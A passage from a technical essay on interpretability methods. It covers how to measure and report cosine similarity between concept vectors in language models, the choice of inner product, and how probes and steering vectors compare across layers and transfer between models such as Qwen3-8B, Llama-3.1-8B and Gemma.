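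The correction breaks down when agreement is very low. *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulated noisy measurements with known true correlations. In a sizable share of the low-reliability runs, the product of the two estimated reliabilities was zero or negative, so the correction could not be calculated. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* treats an effect with a reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable and accepts 0.6 or more as reliable. Those limits seem sensible for concept vectors too. Below 0.3, a small cosine is not evidence that two concepts are unrelated, and the only real remedy is to use more texts.

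### Shared texts and formats make cosines too large

The noise formula assumes the two vectors have independent errors. If the vectors are computed from some of the same texts, they share some of their error, which raises the cosine. Scherbakov and colleagues avoided this by computing one concept's vector from one half of the stories and its neighbour's from the other half. In all three models, every concept was more than 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as noise would explain. For example, warmth and empathy are 19 degrees apart, while two vectors for the same concept from separate full sets of stories should differ by about 4 degrees.

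Holding out half the stories does not protect against a flaw that affects every story. If a fraction $f$ of each vector's length lies along the same unintended direction, this adds about $f^2$ to their cosine, which is 0.25 for $f = 0.5$ and 0.01 for $f = 0.1$.

A small component shared by two concept vectors has little effect on their cosine. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, Mandarin stories shifted each vector by 9% to 12% of its length relative to stories in other languages, and part of the shift was common to many concepts. On its own, this would add about 0.01 to the cosine between two vectors computed from Mandarin stories. But a shared component can also be large. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a common set of texts without the concept, which gave their vectors a median cosine of 0.73 within a genre.

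The best remedy is to match the two sides of each contrast. When that isn't possible, one can compute each concept's vector from a different source, or at least compare the result with a baseline of unrelated vectors that have the same flaw. If honesty and fairness have a cosine of 0.73 and so do honesty and geometry, the figure comes from how the vectors were computed.

### The inner product is a choice

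The ordinary cosine gives every entry of an activation equal weight. A more general version replaces the dot product with an inner product, in which a matrix $M$ sets the weights:

$$\langle u, v \rangle_M = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,u_i\,v_j, \qquad \cos_M(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v \rangle_M}{\sqrt{\langle u, u \rangle_M\,\langle v, v \rangle_M}}.$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. Another common choice is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. Using it is equivalent to rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening.

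The choice can change the answer completely. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles in the ordinary sense. Suppose, however, that the two entries vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Weighting by the inverse variances gives

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{4} - 4}{\tfrac{1}{4} + 4} = -0.88,$$

because the second entry now counts 16 times as much as the first, and in that entry the vectors are opposites. Weighting by the variances themselves gives +0.88. This last figure is the correlation between the scores that texts receive along the two directions, since both scores depend mainly on the noisy first entry.

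All three answers are valid. The inverse covariance suits displacements, such as the difference in means, and the covariance suits probes, which change in the opposite way when the coordinates change. The ordinary cosine suits either if there is reason to trust the model's own coordinates.

### The causal inner product

There is some reason not to trust the cosines between a language model's output vectors. Multiplying every token's output vector by an invertible matrix, and every final activation by the inverse transpose of that matrix, leaves each predicted probability the same but may change the cosines a great deal. Xiong (2026) restates this argument in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*.

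Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 to settle the choice by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary without the other, as a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female. Such concepts ought to be at right angles. Their causal inner product aims for this by weighting with the inverse of $\Sigma_\gamma$, the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary:

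$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} \gamma'.$$

Here, a concept's vector is the average difference between the output vectors of paired words, such as English words and their French translations. For a vector computed from final activations, the matching formula uses $\Sigma_\gamma$ instead of its inverse. Confusing the two would change the −0.88 in the example to +0.88. The formula also does not directly apply to earlier layers, where most work on concept vectors is done.

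*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the causal inner product to vectors for 28 language pairs and three other concepts in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. When two language pairs had no language in common, their vectors were usually nearly at right angles. The exceptions tended to involve related languages.

### The atomic inner product

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, start from activations instead of the vocabulary. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few basic units, which they call atoms, and look for an inner product that puts the atoms as close to right angles as possible. In practice, they estimate it from 100,000 activations $k$ per layer, recorded on Wikipedia text:

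$$M = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[k k^\top]\bigr)^{-1}.$$

Hu and colleagues tested the atomic inner product on activations for 128 entities from the WikiData database, using several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma 2. The angles between unrelated activations centred well away from 90 degrees under the ordinary inner product, which again shows anisotropy, but centred on 90 degrees under the atomic one. They conclude that the atomic inner product captures the underlying geometry of the representations.

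The return to 90 degrees is weak evidence for that, because it follows almost entirely from the formula. With this $M$, the squared length of an activation averages exactly $d$ and the product of two independent activations averages at most 1, so their average cosine is at most about $1/d$, or 0.0002 for a width of 4,096. The same would happen with activations from an untrained network, as long as the test activations resembled those used to estimate $M$.

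Atoms also differ from human concepts. In a follow-up that includes Qwen3.5-9B, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared atoms with a dictionary of basic units of meaning. A few of these units matched a single atom, but most were spread over several atoms from different layers. Right angles between atoms therefore don't determine what the angle between the vectors for fear and anger should be.

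### Right angles that come for free

A similar objection applies to the causal inner product. Park and colleagues later reported that hierarchies of concepts also produce right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and they obtained similar ones from random data. Whitening makes the problem worse because it raises the effective number of dimensions from perhaps ten toward several thousand, where almost any two vectors are nearly at right angles.

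Marinov and colleagues accept this point and base their argument on the exceptions. Random data in a high-dimensional space would not make related languages overlap more than unrelated ones, but shared spelling could, without any deeper similarity.

Whitening may also hide real relations. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* applied Park and colleagues' later method, which whitens the activations, to 32 mathematical structures. The method predicts that in a hierarchy, a parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between child and parent, so their cosine should be 0. The measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for unrelated structures and −0.71 for parent and child vectors at right angles. Assuming vectors of equal length, a structure and its parent therefore had a cosine of only 0.08 to 0.10, against 0.02 for unrelated structures.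 Centring without whitening had clearly separated the same kinds of pairs.

Noise may be partly responsible, because whitening amplifies the directions in which activations vary least and each concept had at most 90 texts. Anyone who changes the inner product should therefore use the new one to recompute the split-half agreement and the baseline of unrelated concepts.

### Which quantities survive a change of coordinates

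Yao and colleagues ask how far one can change the coordinates before a given quantity changes, rather than look for the right inner product. Their audit sorts common quantities by the widest set of coordinate changes that leaves each one unchanged.

| Allowed changes | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | The span of a set of vectors; whether one subspace contains another |
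| Rotation, equal scaling of all directions, plus a shift | Cosine between two concept vectors; nearest neighbours; effective number of dimensions |
| Rotation plus a shift | Lengths and distances; absolute size of a steering push; reconstruction error |

Cosine similarity belongs to the middle group. It stays the same if every activation doubles in length, but it can change if one direction is stretched more than another. Adding the same vector to every activation changes the cosine between raw activations, but not between differences in means or centred activations, because the added vector cancels. Computing a difference in means requires no inner product, so the assumption about angles matters only when someone compares two of these difference vectors.

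Some changes of coordinates leave the model's behaviour intact, and which similarity measures they rule out depends on where in the model the vectors are read. Inside an attention head, the model compares a query vector with key vectors by their dot products. Stretching all the keys and shrinking all the queries to match leaves these products unchanged. For example, doubling the first entry of the keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and halving the second changes their cosine from 0 to 0.88, but if the queries are adjusted to match, the model still attends to the same tokens. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. This limits the allowed changes, but Yao and colleagues show that the remaining ones can still alter cosines. The cosine between two keys is therefore not determined by what the model computes.

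Comparing vectors in the residual stream is safer because the exchange between queries and keys has no effect there. Hu and colleagues argue that the freedom at the model's output extends back to every layer, which would undermine cosines in the residual stream as well. This seems too strong for the usual small open models, whose layers divide each activation by its ordinary root-mean-square size before using it. Uneven stretching would therefore change what the model does, while a rotation can leave it unchanged. This is a reason to use the ordinary cosine by default, but a small angle still doesn't guarantee that two concepts are similar.

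Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a model's trained weights is a fact, even if other weights would compute the same function. But they argue that this fact concerns only those weights and the training run that produced them, and that anyone who wants to claim more has to show that it holds across random seeds and training runs. For someone who only wants to steer the released Qwen3-8B, the geometry of its weights is what matters. A claim that language models in general place honesty near fairness needs more evidence than the cosine from one model.

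### Reporting a cosine

A reader can interpret a cosine between two concept vectors if the report includes the following:

- **Source of the vectors:** the model, layer, recipe and number of texts, along with any texts, topics or formats that the two contrasts share.
- **Layers:** for a result over several layers, the average of the cosines at each layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) warns that averaging the vectors first destroys the relationship, because directions rotate from layer to layer.
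- **Geometry:** the inner product, and the set of concepts used for centring, if any.
- **Noise:** each vector's split-half agreement, and the cosine before and after correction.
- **Baseline:** the spread of cosines among unrelated concepts from the same recipe, and the share of those pairs that the reported cosine exceeds.

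## Comparing a concept across layers and across models

Every layer of Qwen3-8B produces activations of 4,096 numbers, so a researcher can compute the cosine between a fear vector from layer 12 and one from layer 24. If the cosine is 0.3, the model may represent something different at the two layers, or it may encode the same thing differently, and a researcher can't tell which from the cosine alone. Activations from models in different families may not even have the same number of dimensions, in which case the cosine can't be computed.

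### Why the cosine falls with distance

Layers of one model do have something in common, since each adds its output to the same running total. A vector written early stays in that total until a later layer cancels it. The cosine can still fall quickly. Suppose each layer adds a new piece to the concept vector, at right angles to everything already there and $r$ times as long as the vector so far. Vectors $k$ layers apart then have a cosine of

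$$(1 + r^2)^{-k/2}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the cosine is 0.89 between neighbouring layers and 0.33 between layers ten apart, even though the early vector is still present in full. A high cosine between neighbouring layers is weak evidence because the architecture nearly guarantees it.

Real layers also remove part of what earlier layers wrote. Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept vector into the parts written by attention and by the feed-forward networks. In Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward networks in layers 8 to 21 partly cancelled the concept vector that reached them, and the one in layer 10 removed about a tenth of it. From layer 22 onward, the feed-forward networks added to it. By layer 18, the total contributions of attention and of the feed-forward networks pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.72). Since the model partly erased and rewrote the vector from layer to layer,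 there is no reason to expect its direction to stay the same.

### Translating a vector or pushing it forward

One remedy is to fit a translation between the layers. The researcher runs neutral texts through the model, records the activations at layers $\ell$ and $m$, and finds the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \lVert h_m(x) - M h_\ell(x) - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M \rVert^2.$$

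The second term keeps the entries of $M$ small. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the offset, so the concept vector $v_\ell$ becomes $M v_\ell$, which can be compared with the vector computed directly at layer $m$.

A stricter version, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only a rotation. It takes the singular value decomposition $U S V^\top$ of the cross-covariance between the two sets of activations and uses $Q = U V^\top$ as the map. A rotation can't stretch some directions and shrink others, so it has much less freedom to create spurious agreement.

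The texts used to fit the map should not include the concept's own contrast. If they do, least squares will tend to send $v_\ell$ close to $v_m$ almost regardless of what the model does in between. Even a map fitted on neutral text describes only correlations. If frightening passages usually mention darkness, the map may predict the later fear vector from the earlier layer's representation of darkness.

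Pushing the vector through the model itself avoids that problem:

1. Run a text normally and record the activations at layer $m$.
2. Run it again with the concept vector added at layer $\ell$, and record layer $m$ again.
3. Subtract the first set from the second, which gives the shift at each token,

$$\delta_m(x) = h_m(x;\, h_\ell + a\,v_\ell) - h_m(x).$$

The cosine between the individual shifts and their average shows whether the push still has a consistent direction at layer $m$. To test whether it has turned into that layer's own vector for the concept, we can measure the cosine between the shifts and $v_m$. For a small push, the average shift is the average derivative times $v_\ell$, the same quantity that the Jacobian lens uses. This test also needs a baseline, since later layers might turn many different pushes into one common shift. Pushing random vectors and vectors for unrelated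 concepts through the same layers would show whether this happens.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

A third approach compares the similarities among concepts instead of translating vectors between layers. If the vector for fear is close to the one for anxiety and far from the one for boredom at both layers, the layers represent fear similarly in that respect, even if they encode it differently. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, applies this idea to many concepts at once. One computes vectors for the same list of concepts at both layers, makes a table of all the pairwise cosines for each layer, and correlates the two tables entry by entry, leaving out each concept's cosine with itself. The layers or models can have different widths because the method compares only the tables.

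Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, is a close relative. Let $X$ have one row per concept and one column per activation entry at the first layer, let $Y$ be the same for the second layer, and subtract the average of each column. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

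where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when the two tables differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The rows can also be texts instead of concepts. CKA works with dot products, so long vectors count for more than they do in a table of cosines.

A few dominant directions can produce much of the agreement in either measure. In Qwen3-8B, the axis from bad to good accounts for 24% of the squared length of the 1,036 concept vectors. If a second model had the same spread of lengths along its axes but agreed with Qwen only on which concepts are good and which are bad, the two models' CKA without the centring step would be about 0.58. It helps to compare each concept's row of cosines as well as the whole table, and to check whether the models agree on more than the first axis.

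### Reasoning vectors from different layers

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) give an example of vectors that look unrelated but have similar effects. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, added a single vector to the output of one layer, and trained that vector with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They repeated this for one layer after another, in both this model and Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors at many different layers gave similar gains in accuracy.

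Sinii and colleagues conclude that the vectors at different layers rely on different learned mechanisms. To test whether an early vector turns into a later one, they traced each Qwen vector's effect through later layers. The resulting shift kept a fairly consistent direction, with a cosine to its own average that always stayed above 0.3, but it soon became almost perpendicular to the vector trained at the layer it had reached. They also trained replacement vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's accuracy.

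At the end of the model, however, the shifts were similar. For vectors from any two layers except the last, the average final shifts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The shift from the last layer's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.21 to the others. Since no layers follow it, this vector can only change the scores of output tokens, and it mainly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt without steering raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In Llama, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step".

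Comparing only the trained vectors would have suggested that they were unrelated. Their similar effects at the end of the model are less surprising given that every vector was trained for the same reward, and some of the similarity may come from a shared preference for certain opening words or formatting. A cosine of 0.75 is also an angle of 41 degrees, so the effects still differ. Even so, the experiment shows why effects at the end of the model are a better basis for comparison than angles between vectors from different layers.

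### Predicting where steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes a way to choose a layer before doing any steering. Its Linear Accessibility Profile applies the logit lens to ordinary activations and counts how often the top token is the right one:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max\, W_U\,\text{norm}\bigl(h_\ell(x_i)\bigr) = t_i\right].$$

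Here $x_i$ is a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", $t_i$ is the correct next token, "France", and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its vocabulary matrix. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, $A$ was zero up to layer 15 for all five main groups of prompts and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24.

The steering vector was the difference in means between prompts with one chosen answer and prompts with other answers. The steering effect was the rise in the chosen answer's probability. Steering tended to work best at the layers where $A$ was high, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. A second test compared 24 concept families, each with two possible answers and matched prompts. A family's highest $A$ across the layers predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

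One demonstration used a vector pointing toward "Paris" on prompts whose answers related to London. Added at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the vector made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle of the model and a common default, it had no effect. A trained logistic probe classified the prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so the information was present in the early layers, but steering there did not change the answer's probability.

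Several details weaken the headline correlations. Both $A$ and the steering effect grow with depth, and after controlling for layer number, the correlation pooled over the five main groups was 0.51. Steering has almost no effect for concepts with $A$ near zero, which raises the correlation across families. Without these concepts, the correlation was 0.50 to 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-2.8B, though still 0.84 to 0.93 in three other models. With the original groups of prompts, which differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18.

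The profile also seems to have little advantage over a simple rule of always steering near layer 24. In Gemma 2 2B, the best steering layer was 22, 23 or 24 for all five main groups. The profile recommended layer 24 for three of them, but for geography it recommended layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22. The profile does rule out the middle layers for this kind of task, but the simple rule avoids them too.

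All the main tests use tasks with a single correct next token, which a concept such as politeness does not have. In these tests, both the predictor and the outcome also depend on the same vocabulary matrix. The paper's refusal example already gives a different result, since the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B was good enough for steering.

### Different layers for reading, steering and describing

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well directions work for probing and steering at ten depths. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the AUROC of the best probe at each layer and the steering effect of the difference in means. This effect is again the shift toward true answers or toward positive words.

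| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.02 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.12 | 0.974 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.07 | 0.970 | 1.10 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

Probing works about equally well at every layer after the first third of the model, but the effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. Truthfulness steering weakened in the later layers of both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Sentiment steering kept getting stronger with depth in Qwen but peaked at the middle layer in Gemma.

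The difference may lie in what the tests require. The sentiment test measures only whether "great" or "terrible" is the more likely next word, and a late push can still change that. The truthfulness test requires the model to score a whole answer, and a push at layer 28 leaves only a few layers to act on it. This would also explain why the Linear Accessibility Profile favours late layers, since its prompts call for a single word. The steering figures are not strictly comparable between layers, because Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit on side effects at each one. For truthfulness in Llama, the limit was about 15 times as large at layer 28 as at layer 4, which makes the failure at layer 28 more convincing.

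For answers of several sentences, the best layers were in the middle. Scherbakov and colleagues found that steering expressed the concept most strongly at layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Probes on single tokens worked best somewhat later, at layers 23, 15 and 24. They were able to predict the best steering layers from the stories alone. Let $f_j$ be the share of the final concept vector that the feed-forward network in layer $j$ writes, and let $c_j$ be $f_j$ relative to what the layers before it have accumulated. With $L$ as the last layer, the predicted effect of steering at layer $\ell$ is

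$$\sum_{j=\ell}^{L} \max(f_j, 0) \prod_{k=\ell}^{j-1} (1 + c_k).$$

A steering vector added early shrinks as it passes through layers that work against the concept, while one added late misses many of the layers that would have built on it. The formula predicted that steering would work best at layers 19, 15 and 23 in the three models. Each prediction was within one layer of the measured best, and the rank correlation between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.91 to 0.96. The test covered only three models and only the middle layers of each, but no term in the formula was fitted to the steering results. In a preliminary note from May 2026, Anthropic similarly reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

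Layers also differ in how well a concept can be read from them. Near the bottom of Qwen3-8B, a token's position along the concept vector reflects the word itself, with a correlation of 0.36 with that word's own leaning toward one pole. At the output, this correlation is only 0.075. In between, the token takes in what came before it, and at layer 22 its correlation with the preceding words is 0.44. Averaging over a long text hides these differences between layers. With the first 64 tokens of a story, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 only at layers 18 to 27, but with 128 tokens it did so at every layer from 1 to 36. The choice of layer therefore matters more for a monitor that has to judge short replies than for a tool that sorts documents.

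Decoded descriptions further limit the choice of layer, because the logit lens works best where the model's internal representation already resembles the output vocabulary, and trained decoders exist only for certain layers. Davarmanesh and colleagues also found that the layers holding a concept's features varied across their 512 concepts and between models, so they chose which layers to steer separately for each concept. The layer where honesty is easiest to read from 64 tokens may be several layers away from the one where adding an honesty vector changes an answer most, so "the layer where the model represents honesty" is not well defined.

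### From one model to another

Two models trained from different random weights may represent the same concepts along different axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that independently trained small transformers, the largest being Pythia-70m, computed the same function in coordinates that differed by an essentially random rotation. A Procrustes fit on a single batch of activations was enough to transfer steering vectors and whole sparse-autoencoder dictionaries between models without retraining. Before the fit, the cosine between two such models' fear vectors would be near zero, even if the vectors matched closely after it.

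Models derived from the same base model mostly keep its axes, so a vector from one can sometimes be used in another without a map. Sinii and colleagues tested this with reasoning vectors trained jointly at all layers, and found that the result can depend on which model supplies the vectors. Vectors from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave the base only 28%. Moving vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also share a base model, made accuracy worse.

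Models from different families need a fitted map. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral texts through models A and B and fitted one map in each direction:

$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}, \qquad h_A \approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}.$$

As with a change of coordinates, steering vectors and probes need separate rules. If A's activation moves by $\delta$, the predicted activation in B moves by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$, so that is the vector to add in B. For a probe, replacing $h_A$ by its prediction from $h_B$ gives

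$$w_A \cdot h_A \approx \bigl(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A\bigr)\cdot h_B + \text{a constant}.$$

The constant shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the AUROC, so the probe for B is $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$, where $M_{B\to A}$ is the map from B to A.

The two maps are separate regressions, and neither is the inverse of the other. For example, if two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.8, the regression slope is 0.8 in both directions, whereas inverting either map would give a slope of 1.25.

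### How well probes and steering vectors transfer

Sadeghi and Becker tested these rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 texts from Wikipedia articles, none of them labelled for truthfulness or sentiment. For probes, the table gives the transferred probe's above-chance AUROC as a share of that of the target model's own probe. For steering, it gives the effect of the transferred difference-in-means vector as a share of the effect of the target model's own vector, compared at strengths that produce the same side effect.

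| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% and steering vectors kept 44% to 93%, with the probe doing better in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count at least 80% as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. Nine cases were inconclusive under this rule, mostly because the steering result fell between 50% and 80%. Both the probe and the steering vector transferred strongly in two sentiment cases, but only the probe did for truthfulness from Llama to Gemma.

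The gap between probes and steering is probably smaller than the table suggests, because AUROC understates losses near the top of its range. Measured by $d'$, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of their performance and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases instead of 11. They still beat steering in all six truthfulness cases. The 12 cases come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model would affect eight of them.

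The maps may account for part of the loss in steering. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on text about the concepts. A poor translation of the truthfulness direction would weaken steering even if both models represented truthfulness the same way. Fitting the maps on more varied text would help show how much of the loss comes from the maps and how much from differences between the models.

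The evidence for using different rules for probes and steering vectors is stronger. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors instead of the rule for probes, the share of AUROC above chance fell from 86–91% to between −10% and 17%. Gemma's truthfulness vector steered Llama 62% as well as Llama's own vector when carried over with the rule for steering vectors, but steered it slightly in the wrong direction (−13%) with the rule for probes. For steering, the rule for steering vectors worked better in all 12 cases.

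The two rules give the same result under a pure rotation, so a Procrustes map can be used to check how close the families are to McCann's rotated copies. It carried probes about as well as the fitted maps in 10 of the 12 cases and clearly worse in the other two, which moved sentiment probes into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not test it for steering.

In those same two cases, the translated sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, no better than vectors computed from shuffled labels. Yet the translated vectors steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own vector did. The cosines were probably low because a large part of Gemma's difference-in-means vector neither detects sentiment nor steers it. The translated vectors were much closer to Gemma's regularised directions, with cosines reaching 0.50 and 0.64. A near-zero cosine between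 a translated vector and the target model's own can therefore result from components of one vector that are irrelevant to the concept.

Concepts that can be steered in one model may also be steerable in another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that accessibility scores from Gemma 2 2B predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B with a rank correlation of 0.88. Someone could therefore screen a long list of concepts on a small model first, at least for single-word answers. Concepts that don't steer in any model raise this correlation too.

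### The same relations, different words

Scherbakov and colleagues compared models without mapping one model's vectors onto another's. For each of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, they computed all 536,130 pairwise cosines among the 1,036 concept vectors, then used representational similarity analysis to compare the models at matching relative depths. The cosines agreed strongly between models throughout the middle third of their depth. When they compared each concept separately, using its cosines to the other 1,035, the median rank correlation between models was 0.987, and nine in ten concepts were above 0.967. "Active listening" and "setting boundaries" exceeded 0.994. The least consistent concepts were procedures, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868.

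The three models agree on much more than which concepts are good or bad. Each of Qwen's six main axes of variation had a counterpart in the other two models, in the same order, and the concepts' positions on matching axes correlated at 0.93 to 0.99. The second axis, for example, runs from order to improvisation, and the fifth from admitted uncertainty to false confidence. Together, the six axes account for about two thirds of the typical concept vector's squared length.

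Different models' vectors for the same concept promote few of the same words. Scherbakov and colleagues passed each vector through its own model's vocabulary matrix and took the top 20 tokens. The overlap between two models' lists, calculated as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens, averaged 0.028, or about one shared token per pair of lists. Lists for different concepts overlapped by 0.001. Restricting the lists to English content words and ignoring their endings raised the overlap to 0.055, against 0.004 by chance. For "speculation", Qwen's list includes "dream" and "ideas", Llama's has "depending" and "certain", and Gemma's has "imagine" and "imagination".

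Part of the mismatch is superficial, because the models have different vocabularies and the lists contain word fragments and several languages. Qwen's cooperation vector promotes the Korean word for "together", although none of the stories were in Korean. A concept's word overlap was also unrelated to how well its relations matched across models (correlation −0.06). Comparing two models by their logit-lens readouts could therefore miss nearly all the agreement in the cosines.

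The correlations may be high simply because all three models were given the same stories, with the same pole first in every pair. If the stories about warmth and those about empathy share vocabulary and plots, any model that encodes the text will place the two vectors close together. One check is to build the same table of cosines from word counts alone and measure how much of the agreement remains after controlling for it. Another is to give each model stories by a different writer, since the choice of writer changes the vectors even within one model.

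Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that any one of the three models can be used in place of the others for broad questions about neighbourhoods and clusters, so cross-model validation is unnecessary. The results on these stories support that for questions about which concepts lie near each other. They don't extend to steering, where a vector lost 7% to 56% of its effect when moved between model families.

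## Whether similar vectors carry the same concept

Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers, but whether two vectors carry the same concept also depends on what the model does with them. Suppose a later computation responds to a push $v$ in the simplest possible way,

$$\text{effect} = g \cdot v,$$

where $g$ is a fixed direction. If $g = (1, 1)$, the pushes $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both have an effect of 2, although they are at right angles. If $g = (0, 1)$, the pushes $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have effects of 1 and −1, although their cosine is 0.98. Angle and effect can therefore come apart in both directions even in a perfectly linear model. How often they do so in real models is an empirical question, and the experiments on it vary a lot in quality.

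### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for code

In 2024, a researcher found hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in computer code. The researcher started with a vector of length 7, added at layer 8, then used gradient descent to find a second vector that was orthogonal to the first but produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. The researcher then found a third vector orthogonal to both, and so on. Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model answer in code.

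It would be easy to conclude that the model stores hundreds of separate representations of code, but a single direction $g$ is a simpler explanation. For any set of mutually orthogonal vectors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos^2(v_i, g) \le 1.$$

The typical cosine between 800 such vectors and $g$ can therefore be as high as 0.035. The later vectors had a length of about 20, so even with this small cosine each could push the model by 0.7 along $g$. The original vector, with a length of 7, would need a cosine of 0.1 for the same push. On this account, each vector has a small component along the code direction, and the rest of the vector has little effect.

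Two further observations are consistent with this. The later vectors stopped producing code when the researcher scaled them down to a length of 7. The plain average of the first 20 also failed to produce code, but the average of $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and averages produced code once the researcher corrected for this. It is still odd that so much extra length did so little harm, although the optimisation was in effect searching for harmless additions.

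By the same reasoning, two concept vectors can do the same thing and still have a cosine of only 0.1. This happens if they share an active part and each also has its own inert part that is three times as long, at right angles to both the active part and the other vector's inert part.

### The same function from different seeds

Answering in code is a broad behaviour that many different vectors might trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a much more specific behaviour in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They gave a numerical function, such as $3x + 2$, a meaningless six-letter codename and showed Gemma 3 12B examples of its inputs and outputs. They froze the model's weights and trained a single vector, added only at the codename, to make the model predict the outputs. The steered model could then often describe the function in words or write it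 as code, although the vector had not been trained for either task.

Retraining with different random seeds gave vectors with low cosines to one another. The trained vectors can also be compared with a difference vector, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename. The difference vector also steered well in early layers, yet the trained vectors were no closer to the one for their own function than to those for other functions. Comparing a cosine with a baseline of unrelated concepts is usually the best safeguard against misreading it, but here it would have wrongly suggested that the trained and difference vectors carried different concepts.

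This is the most convincing case of different vectors with the same effect, because a model is unlikely to describe $3x + 2$ by accident. However, Wang and colleagues added their vectors just before a normalisation step that can stretch some entries more than others, so the cosines between them may be different where the vectors enter the residual stream.

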